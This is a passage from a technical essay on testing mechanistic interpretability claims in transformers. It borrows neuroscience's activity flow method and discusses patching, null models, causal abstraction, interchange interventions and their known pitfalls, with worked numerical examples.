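| CLIP | 27.0% | 82.3% | 31.1% | 53.8% |

The ViT circuit scores 64 percentage points higher than a random circuit on faithfulness but only 19 points higher on causality. It also scores 12 points higher than the CLIP circuit on faithfulness, although their causality scores are almost the same. Faithfulness, the output score, is therefore a poor indicator of how strongly the parts of a circuit affect one another.

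Even a perfectly accurate circuit could have a causality score below 100%, because features outside the circuit also contribute to the activity of features within it. Ablating a feature that inhibits others would also lower the score, because those features would become more active, even if the connection is real. The score therefore does not show that nearly half of the connections are false. It measures whether later features become less active, but not whether each one does so by the amount the circuit predicts.

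In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images, and tried to correct its tendency to give objects certain colours. Changing features chosen from an attribution graph worked more often than changing only the feature they wanted to explain. It also destroyed the object in the image less often than changing the same number of features chosen simply because they were active together, which is a form of functional connectivity. People labelled the images without knowing which ones came from an intervention.

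This is direct evidence that the graph contains causal information that correlations lack, at least for this problem. Mazur and colleagues had inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find cases to test. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked, which makes the comparison fairer. But the comparison does not show how often a randomly chosen graph would be useful.

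## Running the activity flow test on a transformer

No published study appears to have run the complete activity flow test on a transformer. Researchers have mapped the connections between attention heads and have predicted some activations from others. But nobody seems to have fixed a set of measured connections and then used it to generate activity on new prompts. On GPT-2 Small, the steps would be:

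1. Choose the nodes. The simplest choice is the model's 144 attention heads. Each needs an activation that can be positive or negative, such as the position of its output along the direction in which that output varies most.
2. Measure the weight of the connection from each head to every head in a later layer. The measurement can use the model's own weights, its activity on a large and varied body of text, or patching, which means overwriting one head's output and recording how another head responds.
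3. Freeze the weights and write down which scores would count as failure.
4. Run the intact model on new prompts and record every head.
5. For each target head, multiply the recorded activations of its sources by the frozen weights and add up the results. The target's own recording stays out of the sum.
6. Compare the generated activations with the recorded ones, using R² as well as r, and repeat the comparison with scrambled connections.

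As in most brain studies, each value here is generated in one step from recorded activity. A harder version of the test would record only the first few layers and generate all the later ones in order, so that errors could build up.

### A simulation that cannot fail

A simulation that included every component, weight and nonlinear function would match the recorded activations perfectly, but it would be useless as a test because it would just be running the model again (a forward pass). Neuroscientists don't have this problem because nobody has a complete set of a human brain's weights.

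The test is informative only if the simulation leaves something out. It can have fewer nodes, fewer connections or a simpler rule for turning inputs into outputs, and each omission is a claim that the missing part matters little. Suppose a target receives flows of 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 from four sources, for a total of 5. A model with all four sources must give 5, while one with only the two strongest gives 4.5, which is close. But if the fourth source contributes 6 on another prompt, the smaller model will be badly wrong.

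Simpler rules can fail too. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) tried to reproduce the contribution of the MLPs in BERT, an early transformer from Google, with a linear rule. The best linear fit left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. An activity flow model that treated these MLPs as linear would therefore have a real chance of failing.

A larger model is less likely to fail, so the score means little unless the number of nodes and connections is also given. An R² of 0.9 from 50 connections is a much stronger result than the same score from all 9,504 forward connections between the heads of GPT-2 Small. The total is that large because the residual stream links every component to all later ones, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains.

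A simulation can predict held-out activity without supporting a circuit explanation if the researcher fits it freely to the kind of activity it has to predict. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast activity inside Qwen3.5-9B, a language model from Alibaba. From the model's activation at the last token of a prompt, the network predicted the same layer's average activation during the model's answer. After training on 10,000 prompts, it reached an R² of 0.76 on 1,000 other prompts. The network forecasts held-out activations well, but it uses no measured connections between components, so its accuracy is not evidence for any particular circuit.

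Interpretability researchers already use the word "simulation" for another test, which doesn't use connections. A language model reads a short description of what a feature detects and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of a text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines the score as the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This test checks whether the description is right, whereas an activity flow model has to show where the feature's activity comes from.

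### Measuring the connections

The usual summaries of the model's own weights don't fit into the activity flow equation. For example, the wiring strength that Li and colleagues calculate is never negative and isn't in units of activity, so a strength of 5 doesn't mean that the target rises by 5, or even that it rises. The full weight matrices contain the sign and scale of each effect, but a simulation that uses all of them comes close to repeating the forward pass.

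The summaries can also miss known connections. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) calculated a similar strength for pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier experiments had shown to interact, including heads in the indirect object circuit. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs, apparently because a head can write many different signals to the stream and a later head may use only one of them.

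Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's output matrix into 64 components, each of which writes in a single direction. One component of an S-inhibition head had a connection to a name mover head that was five standard deviations stronger than the average for the S-inhibition head's components. Deleting the strongest component from an S-inhibition head generally weakened the name mover's preference for attending to the correct name by 7% to 14%, but had little effect for one of the heads. The method found such signals in two of the three routes by which one head can affect another, but not in the route through the later head's keys, which help determine which positions it attends to.

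*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines weights with activity to estimate how much a model uses a connection. It multiplies the activity of the two components by the overlap between the direction the earlier one writes to and the direction the later one reads from, then averages the result over text. The average is useful for ranking connections, and the study checks selected ones by intervening on the weights. But a connection that matters a lot on a few prompts could have a low average.

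Researchers who estimate a transformer's connections from activity alone have far more data than neuroscientists do with brain scans. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has 132 earlier heads as possible sources, and a regression could estimate their weights from 100,000 tokens or more, without any measurement noise. Choosing how to describe each head's activity is harder. Li and colleagues use the size of its output, which discards the direction. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) compares the full lists of numbers that two heads produce by finding the combinations of entries that correlate most strongly. This keeps more of the relationship, but the resulting similarity score doesn't provide a way to convert one head's activity into another's.

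Patching gives the most direct evidence of influence. If lowering head A's activation from 5 to 3 lowers head B's from 4 to 3.4, the weight from A to B is 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3. However, the researcher has to decide whether other components can respond to the patch. Suppose A drives C with a weight of 1, C drives B with a weight of 1, and A has no direct connection to B. When A is 2, C and B are also 2. If C is free to respond, patching A changes B by the full amount, so A and C each appear to have a weight of 1 on B. The activity flow model then generates 2 + 2 = 4 for B, counting the same activity twice. Holding C at its recorded value while patching A gives the correct direct weight of 0.

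Many patching studies measure a different effect. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), for example, replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and recorded how much the model's final predictions changed. This shows which connections matter for the output, but an activity flow model needs each connection's effect on the component that receives its signal.

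Patching every pair of nodes takes a lot of compute, so researchers might use correlations to decide which pairs to patch. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) tried this on GPT-2 Small in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*. Their nodes were points in the residual stream, each at a particular layer and token. They patched each node, recorded the effect on the output, and ranked pairs of nodes by how closely their effects correlated across prompts. On a separate set of prompts, they then measured how strongly the first node in each pair influenced the second. The average influence was 0.37 for highly ranked pairs and 0.12 for random ones. Ranking by partial correlation, which is meant to remove shared causes, did slightly worse, at 0.31. This small pilot study suggests that correlations are a reasonable guide to which pairs to patch.

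### Shared input from the residual stream

In brain recordings, leakage comes mainly from blurred signals and shared stimuli. In a transformer, the main risk is the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the stream and passes the total to the next layer.

Suppose one entry of the stream has a variance of 99 before a layer, and the layer adds an independent amount with a variance of 1. Someone who knows nothing about the layer could predict that the entry will stay the same. The error would have a variance of 1 out of a total of 100, so R² would be 0.99.

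Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, found this pattern in real models. They measured how well the best linear rule could predict the stream at one layer from the stream at the layer before, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores were close to 1 in every model they tested, including versions of GPT, Llama and OPT. When they subtracted the earlier stream and predicted only what the layer had added, the scores fell considerably. They attribute the high scores partly to how little each layer adds. The target in an activity flow test should therefore be a component's own output, never the stream that contains it.

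The stream also makes heads in the same layer correlate, although they can't influence each other on the same token. The standard brain procedure, which uses every other node as a source, would assign weights to these impossible connections. It would also use heads in later layers, which the target may influence. Using only sources from earlier layers avoids both problems.

Li and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B shows how strong the correlations within a layer can be. Each layer has 32 heads in eight groups of four. The heads in a group share two weight matrices, which determine how they represent each position and what information they take from it. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that heads in the same group would have more similar connections and activity than heads in different groups. They ran about 50,000 tokens through the model and tested the predictions against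 10,000 random shuffles of the heads.

All the predictions held. After the researchers removed the effect of the stream's overall size, correlations between heads in the same layer had an average strength of 0.36 within a group and 0.18 across groups. An algorithm that sorted heads by their correlations, without being told the groups, placed 79.5% of heads with the majority of their group, compared with 68.5% in the shuffled versions. The shared matrices almost guaranteed similar connections for two of the three routes between heads, but not the result for activity, because each head also has its own matrices.

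This is good evidence that the correlations reflect real features of the model's design. However, no activity flows between the heads in a group. Their correlation of 0.36 comes from shared input and shared matrices, so an activity flow model could predict one head well from another even though the two are not connected.

Restricting the sources to earlier layers doesn't remove every shared cause. For example, two heads in different layers may both respond to commas. Li and colleagues' correction for the size of the stream might not help either. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) on one token and (5, 0) on another. Its size is 5 both times, but two heads that read only the first entry will both go from 3 to 5, so correcting for size doesn't change their correlation.

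Controlling for the entire stream would also remove the influence of the source heads, which reach the target through the stream. It is better to include the token embeddings and MLP outputs as separate sources. In the comma example, the regression could then give weight to the comma's embedding instead of the earlier head. This is a major advantage over brain scans, where the shared cause may lie in an unrecorded region. Li and colleagues left the MLPs out of their network, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

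Attention also moves information between tokens. In the indirect object circuit, the duplicate token heads act at the second "John", while the S-inhibition heads use their information at the end of the sentence. Correlating heads on the same token, as Li and colleagues did, can miss such a connection. A researcher could include sources from earlier tokens and weight them by how strongly the target attends to each one. But the attention pattern is part of the target's own activity, so using the recorded pattern creates another leak. For a name mover head, whose main role is to attend to the right name, the pattern would reveal most of what the simulation is supposed to predict. The researcher has to either make the simulation generate the pattern as well, or use sentences with a fixed layout and treat each head at each position as a separate node.

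### Null models and criteria for failure

A fair null model keeps the order of the layers and the number of connections between each pair of layers, and changes only which heads are connected. If the measured map has 20 connections from layer 3 to layer 7, so does every scrambled map. Scrambling all the connections at random would be too easy a comparison, because it would send activity backwards from later layers to earlier ones. With the layer structure fixed, a higher score for the measured map has to come from which heads it connects, not just from which layers tend to exchange information.

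If the researcher scales the real weights to fit the first body of text, they should also scale the weights in the scrambled maps to fit it. Otherwise the scrambled maps may fail only because their totals are too large or too small.

The choice of comparison also matters for circuits proposed from correlations. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) groups heads that are active together and picks the most clearly defined group. It then ablates that group and compares the damage with that from ablating five matched sets of random heads. This comparison tests whether the group, which the correlations only suggest, matters more than other heads.

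Even careful scrambling of a map can fail to rule out a simpler explanation. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri used their maps of patching effects to identify which of two kinds of altered sentence had produced each map. Their classifier was right 100% of the time. When they scrambled where the connections led, accuracy fell to 50.5%, about chance, and shuffling the weights had a similar effect. But a classifier given only the text of the sentences was also right 100% of the time, because the two kinds differed in how often each name appeared. An activity flow study should therefore include a model that predicts each head's activation from the words and their positions alone. If that model does just as well, the score is not evidence for the connections.

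*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 position paper, argues that researchers should declare all of these choices in advance in a "graph contract". The contract states what the nodes are, how effects are turned into connections, which prompts are used, what the null model preserves and what the map is supposed to predict. Without one, the paper argues, claims about a network's organisation may mainly reflect how the researchers processed the data.

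The paper also proposes a first experiment, in which the nodes are attention heads and the connections are patching effects. Researchers would fix the number of connections before measuring the network's shape, then test whether the shape helps predict patching effects that were left out of the map. The claim fails if the network is no different from null models with the same layer order and density, or if the prediction is no better than one based on the number of components. The paper reports no transformer experiments, so nobody yet knows how hard these criteria are to meet in practice.

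This experiment is close to an activity flow test but would need two changes. First, it would have to predict the activation of each head instead of how well patching restores a behaviour. Second, it would have to allow negative connections. It represents connections as non-negative numbers, so positive and negative effects would have to be kept in separate networks. An activity flow model needs both in the same sum so that a flow of 3 and a flow of −3 cancel out.

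### Prompts that differ in kind

New prompts are a weak test if they resemble the ones used to estimate the connections. Suppose a target adds two inputs and outputs the total, unless the total is negative, in which case it outputs 0:

target = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

If both inputs are positive on all the text used for the estimate, the total is never negative. Regression then gives each connection a weight of 1 and fits the data perfectly. The simulation also passes every held-out test with positive inputs. For inputs of 5 and 4, for example, the simulation and the target both give 9.

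A new prompt produces inputs of −2 and 1. The simulation gives −2 + 1 = −1, but the target gives 0. The simulation's weights are right, but its rule lacks the threshold, and more prompts with positive inputs would not have revealed this mistake.

Some prompts with a negative input would also fail to reveal a difference between the simulation and the target. For inputs of −1 and 3, both give 2. A new prompt is a useful test only if it takes the target into a state where the proposed rule and a plausible alternative give different answers.

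The choice of text can also hide errors in the weights. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, weights of 2 and 0 predict just as well as weights of 1 and 1. But for inputs of 4 and 1, the first pair gives 8 and the second gives the correct 5. To test a simulation of the indirect object circuit, a researcher could therefore change the order of the names, repeat both names, or use sentences that mention three people. Sentences on which GPT-2 Small gives the wrong name would be especially useful, since a correct simulation should also reproduce the activity behind the model's mistakes.

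In real transformers, attention and the MLPs can make the effect of one head on another depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) measured this with prompts that list which arrows exist between three points, A, B and C. They kept the listed arrows the same and changed the question, asking either whether there is a path from A to C through B or whether an arrow leads directly from A to C.

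In Falcon-H1-1.5B, a small open-weight model, pushing one head by one standard deviation in a chosen direction changed a later head by −0.0145 standard deviations when the question was about the path, but by +0.001 when it was about the direct arrow. The first head's effect on another head more than doubled, from 0.011 to 0.024. These effects are small, but they show that a weight frozen under one instruction can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign under another.

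Mohapatra and Bassett found a similar dependence in versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B that they had trained further on such tasks. Each model had to decide whether two arrows were both present. The researchers added the same change to one head's output when the other arrow was present, so that the fact they were targeting could decide the answer, and when it was absent. The squared response of a later head was 1.4 times as large with the other arrow present for Gemma and 1.5 times as large for Qwen, whereas one fixed weight would have made the responses equal.

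### Predicting one head's response from another

The same study contains the published experiment closest to an activity flow test on a transformer. The experiment used one pair of heads in each of the original Gemma and Qwen models. The prompts again listed facts about arrows, and the model had to report whether a particular one was present.

For each prompt, the researchers pushed the earlier head's output forwards and backwards along two directions and recorded how the later head changed. They turned these measurements into a map from changes in the earlier head to changes in the later one. If each head's activity were a single number, and a change of 4 in the earlier head produced a change of 2 in the later one, the map would be a weight of 0.5.

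They then replaced the earlier head's output with its output from a prompt that differed in one fact. If this changed the earlier head's output by 3, the map would predict a change of 1.5 in the later head. They had not used the later head's actual response to build the map, so it was held-out data.

The researchers also made maps after editing the model's internal activity so that it answered about a different fact, although the written question stayed the same. This let them compare the map for the model's current state with an average of the maps from before and after the edit. The table shows the squared error of each prediction as a share of the error from predicting no change at all:

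| Model | Map for the current state | Average of the two maps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 18% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 85% |

In Gemma, a linear map predicts most of the response, and taking the map from the right state cuts the error by more than half. In Qwen, even the better map improves only modestly on predicting no response. Part of the error may arise because the researchers averaged the results for the two directions when they built the maps. If those directions were at right angles, the average would predict only half of the true response to a change along either one.

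This test made prediction easier than the full test does in three ways. The researchers measured a new map for every prompt instead of freezing one map and applying it to other prompts. They derived the two directions from differences between prompts with a fact and prompts without it, so the change they had to predict was similar in kind to the changes used for the map. They also supplied the measured change in the earlier head. Mohapatra and Bassett describe predicting on new graphs and instructions, without new measurements for each prompt, as a central question for future work.

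In another respect, their test was harder than the tests in most activity flow studies, because the map had to predict the effect of an intervention and not just activity in the undisturbed model. But they compared its predictions only with those of the averaged map and with a prediction of no change. Comparing it with a map from another prompt, or from another earlier head in the same layer, would show how much of Gemma's good result depends on having the right connection.

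## What observation leaves open and what interventions settle

The case for believing a successful activity flow model usually runs like this:

1. The researcher measured the connections without using the activity that the model has to generate.
2. The target's own activity stayed out of the inputs.
3. The model generated that activity accurately.
4. Models with scrambled connections failed.
5. So activity probably reaches the target over the connections in the model.

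The first four statements can all be true while the fifth is false.

### What each step rules out

Measuring the connections separately stops the researcher from tuning them to fit the activity being predicted. But it doesn't remove a false connection created by a hidden common cause, because that cause often acts both at rest and during a task. Regions that the target drives can also improve the prediction of the target's activity.

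Keeping the target out of the inputs prevents the model from copying the answer, but the held-out activity still comes from the same undisturbed system. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes AI models trained on simulated Newtonian orbits. The models predicted orbits accurately but failed on related physics tasks, which suggests that they had not learned Newton's laws. The paper also cites Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well with a false account of how they move.

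Scrambling rules out only rival models that don't preserve the correlations in the data. Suppose that of 1,000 candidate models of a region, 10 are causally right, 90 predict well because of false connections, and 900 predict badly. A test that rejects all 900 raises the share of causally right models from 1% to 10%, so a model that passes is still probably wrong.

This is why Cole calls good prediction necessary but not sufficient. Cole responds by adding constraints from brain data. An enormous number of possible artificial networks would respond more to faces than to other pictures, but far fewer would also use connections and input activity measured in a brain. In the example, diffusion scans might show that 60 of the 90 false models rely on connections with no physical pathway. Of the 40 models left, 10 are right, so the chance rises to 25%. More recordings of the same kind might not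 have removed any of the 90.

The reply is good against arbitrary networks but weaker against a rival built from the same correlations, because those correlations can't be evidence against it. Hidden common causes can improve predictions, so Cole advises researchers to choose connectivity methods on causal principles rather than on prediction accuracy alone. The fifth statement therefore depends on separate evidence that the method finds real connections.

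### Two inputs that always agree

A simple function shows what intervening adds. Suppose that a component receives two signals, a and b, and outputs the larger one:

output = max(a, b)

On every input that the researcher observes, a and b happen to be equal. Three wrong explanations then fit perfectly, however much data the researcher collects: the component copies a, it copies b, or it averages them. They differ once the researcher starts from a = b = 3 and changes one signal at a time:

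| Explanation | Nothing changed | a set to 0 | b set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Copies b | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Averages them | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Actual output | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Two interventions refute all three explanations. A third, setting both signals to 0, lowers the output to 0, which shows that at least one of the signals matters. A researcher who ran only the first two might wrongly conclude that neither does.

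Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this mistake by defining X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Setting a to 0 has no effect while b is 3, but raising a to 5 changes the output to 5, so a is a direct cause. One intervention without an effect therefore can't show that a connection is missing. This matters in practice because, as they note, researchers can switch off many attention heads in language models without much effect on important kinds of performance.

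Even the four measurements so far, including the one with both signals at 0, leave a rival standing. The component might take an average in which each signal counts in proportion to its own size:

output = (a² + b²) ÷ (a + b), or 0 if both signals are 0

This gives 3 when both signals are 3, 3 when either one is 0, and 0 when both are. Setting b to 1 and leaving a at 3 distinguishes the two, because the larger signal is 3 and the weighted average is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. Researchers can also change a component without silencing it, and such changes may reveal more.

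### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) counted how many explanations fit a network small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in more than one way. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either.

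The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron in it a logic gate consistent with the neuron's activity. There were on average 535.8 ways to do this per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their steps to places in the network. The researchers tested these fits by intervening on the neurons, so interventions had not narrowed the explanations down to one either.

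Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect fits for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

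These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Two explanations count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a redundant network may run it in both places. The XOR inputs also cluster around four combinations, so there are few cases in which a neuron's activity could rule out a proposed gate. A more worrying result is that two different algorithms passed the same causal test. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not have this problem, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

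Some philosophers don't think explanations need to be unique. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts. A biologist can find real mechanisms at the level of an organ, its cells or the molecules inside them. On this view, researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

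That argument is persuasive for explanations at different levels, but it doesn't help with "copies a" and "copies b", which are at the same level and lead to different predictions about what happens when a changes. Méloux and colleagues anticipated the argument by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification allowed. They add that a pragmatic researcher might still accept several explanations if each can be used to predict and control the network well enough for the purpose.

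### Different features for the same activity

The nodes themselves may not be unique. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained separately on the same model can produce different individual features, although the larger subspaces those features occupy are more reproducible.

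Suppose that two neurons have activations of 3 and 1. One set of features uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both describe the activity exactly:

(3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

A target that reads only the first neuron receives 3 in either case. One feature supplies all 3 with the first set, while with the second, one feature supplies 2 and the other supplies 1. The two activity flow models generate the same activation but differ in which features it comes from.

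Here an intervention doesn't show which model is right. Removing the feature (1, 0) leaves the target with 0, removing (1, 1) leaves it with 1, and each model correctly predicts the result of removing its own feature. Choosing between them takes other evidence, such as whether earlier parts of the network control the two neurons separately. We could avoid the choice by making a claim about the whole subspace, such as that the target depends only on these two neurons.

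### Swapping in a value from another input

Setting a signal to 0 tests whether it matters. To find out what it represents, researchers use an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a run on a different input. They then check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect: either both contain matching objects, or neither does. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

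B₁ = whether the first two objects match

B₂ = whether the last two objects match

answer = whether B₁ and B₂ are the same

Suppose the input is a pair of stars and a pair of circles. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes. In a second input, the first pair is a star and a square, so B₁ is "no match". If the researcher runs the algorithm on the first input but takes B₁ from the second, the answer becomes no. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by copying the activity that supposedly represents B₁. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

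Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation between their states under which corresponding interventions always have corresponding effects. The translation can ignore detail. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compare the numbers x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

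If the numbers are 5 and 2, the neurons' activations are 3 and 0. If the numbers are equal, both activations are 0. The translation maps equal activations to "match" and unequal ones to "no match", and discards the size of the difference.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. When Geiger and other researchers looked for the same algorithm in a trained network, they couldn't find B₁ and B₂ in separate groups of neurons, but they did find them after rotating the activity, which means describing it by new directions that each combine several neurons. The usual method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by adjusting it until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers.

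This is much stronger evidence than decoding a variable from the network's activity. Millière and Buckner compare decoding to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry the information, but the pond doesn't use it. An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the information it carries. However, the researcher now fits the translation to the results of interventions, much as an activity flow model might fit its weights to task activations. Agreement under interventions also doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is represented, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026).

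### When the mapping does the work

The objection to causal abstraction is that a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that the network's internal activity is different for every input and that each possible output has some internal state that can produce it.

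Roughly, this works because a swap usually creates a combination of values that no ordinary input produces. An unrestricted translation can map each new combination to whatever internal state makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The translation then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce the outputs.

Experiments with Pythia, a family of open language models, confirmed this. The task was to identify the indirect object, and the algorithm used the order of the names to decide which name to output. With a flexible translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. Perfect accuracy under intervention therefore doesn't show that a network implements the algorithm.

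One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear translations. These performed badly on the untrained language models and approached a perfect score only as the largest model learned the task, so the restriction excludes the worst cases. But some networks store information non-linearly. A small recurrent network, for example, can use the direction of its activity to represent a symbol and the magnitude to represent the symbol's position in a sequence. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

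A second reply is to demand that the translation work on new kinds of input. When the researchers tested a flexible translation on sentences with names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it elsewhere. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the question of which translations to accept is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. Testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because many of the learned translations did work on those.

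Linear translations are not safe either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections. Let g be this neuron's activation, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let n be a separate signal that makes the next verb plural when positive and singular when negative. n is −1 for both "man" and "woman", since both are singular.

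A linear translation can make it seem that gender controls the verb. It describes the activity by two new variables:

u = g

v = 2g − n

For "man", u is −1 and v is −2 + 1 = −1. For "woman", u is +1. The researcher runs the model on "man", replaces u with the value from "woman", and leaves v alone. Translating back to the original signals gives n = 2u − v = 2 + 1 = 3. The verb signal has risen from −1 to 3, so the model now favours a plural verb. The reverse swap takes the signal below zero, so this absurd rule passes the test every time.

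The swap isn't a proper intervention on gender, because it changes the verb signal directly. If the researcher changed g and held n at −1, the output would stay the same, so g fails Millière and Buckner's definition of a direct cause. Recordings of the undisturbed model would also show the error. If gender controlled the verb signal, n would differ between "man" and "woman", but it is −1 for both. An activity flow test that required the rule to generate n on ordinary sentences would reject it, even though the interventions supported it.

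The researchers found such features, which they call parasite features, in real models. In Pythia-1B, a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation linked the subject's gender to the verb's number. A more plausible case came from Llama-3.1-8B, which can add two-digit numbers. The proposed variable was whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the more flexible translation controlled the answer well.

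The researchers then removed the two directions that the translation used. Accuracy on ordinary sums hardly changed, falling from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% when they removed random pairs of directions. This is good evidence that the model doesn't normally rely on the supposed carry variable, though another part of the model might have compensated. Matching an algorithm under intervention is therefore necessary for an explanation to be right, but not sufficient, which is close to Cole's conclusion about prediction.

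Researchers disagree about how serious these cases are. In an earlier debate, Makelov and colleagues argued that swaps can create an illusion by activating a pathway that the model leaves dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that using directions that later layers ignore isn't necessarily a fault. They also argued, as Méloux and colleagues point out, that the method still meets the goals of predicting and manipulating the model. That may be enough for steering a model's answers, but not for understanding how it normally produces them.

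Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the problem by testing whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether one model's variants resemble the original more than they resemble the other model. On identifying indirect objects, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method could save researchers from analysing a large model if a small one works in the same way, but it relies on an earlier circuit analysis to decide which components are safe to alter.

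### Simulated lesions and real ones

Researchers also often intervene inside an activity flow model, deleting a source, a connection or a whole brain network to see how the generated activation changes. Cole recommends these simulated lesions for finding out which parts of a model produce its result. They are experiments on the model, so deleting a false connection from it will appear to have an important effect.

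A simulated lesion can also be wrong when every connection is right. Suppose that region A drives both S and T, and S also drives T:

S = A

T = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × S

If A is 2, then S is 2 and T is 1 + 1 = 2. In the standard model, deleting A removes its direct flow of 1 and leaves T at 1, because S keeps its recorded activation of 2. In the real brain, silencing A would also silence S, and T would fall to 0. To predict the full effect of a lesion, the simulation has to recalculate S before T.

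The 17 studies in Cole's review took their connections and activations from scans and recordings, not from stimulation. The review leaves comparison with real stimulation to future work. Researchers could use transcranial magnetic stimulation, which activates a patch of brain through the skull with a magnetic pulse, while recording responses elsewhere with EEG. They could also stimulate and record with electrodes inside the skull.

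Cole hopes that such models will eventually predict how an individual patient would respond to stimulation, which could guide treatment. This use needs tests by intervention more than any other use does, because the doctor will be changing the system. Researchers have already tested simulations of animals this way. For example, Shiu and colleagues used their fly model to predict the effects of activating particular neurons, then activated those neurons in real flies.

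### When the rest of the system reacts

A real intervention can also mislead, because the rest of the system responds to it. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song, but permanently destroying the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits that receive input from the region, which makes the region look more essential to singing than it is.

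The opposite error can occur in language models. The backup heads in the indirect object circuit are an example of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablated head. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies between inputs.

Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a backup head adds nothing. When the researcher ablates A, the backup starts to add 2, so the score falls by only 1, although A had been supplying all of it. If the researcher ablates A while holding the backup at its original value of 0, the score falls by 3. The fall of 3 measures A's direct contribution in the intact model, and the fall of 1 measures the effect of losing A when the rest of the model can adjust.

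An activity flow model built on recorded activity would predict the fall of 3. Someone who compared that with the measured fall of 1, without checking whether a backup had taken over, might reject a real connection.

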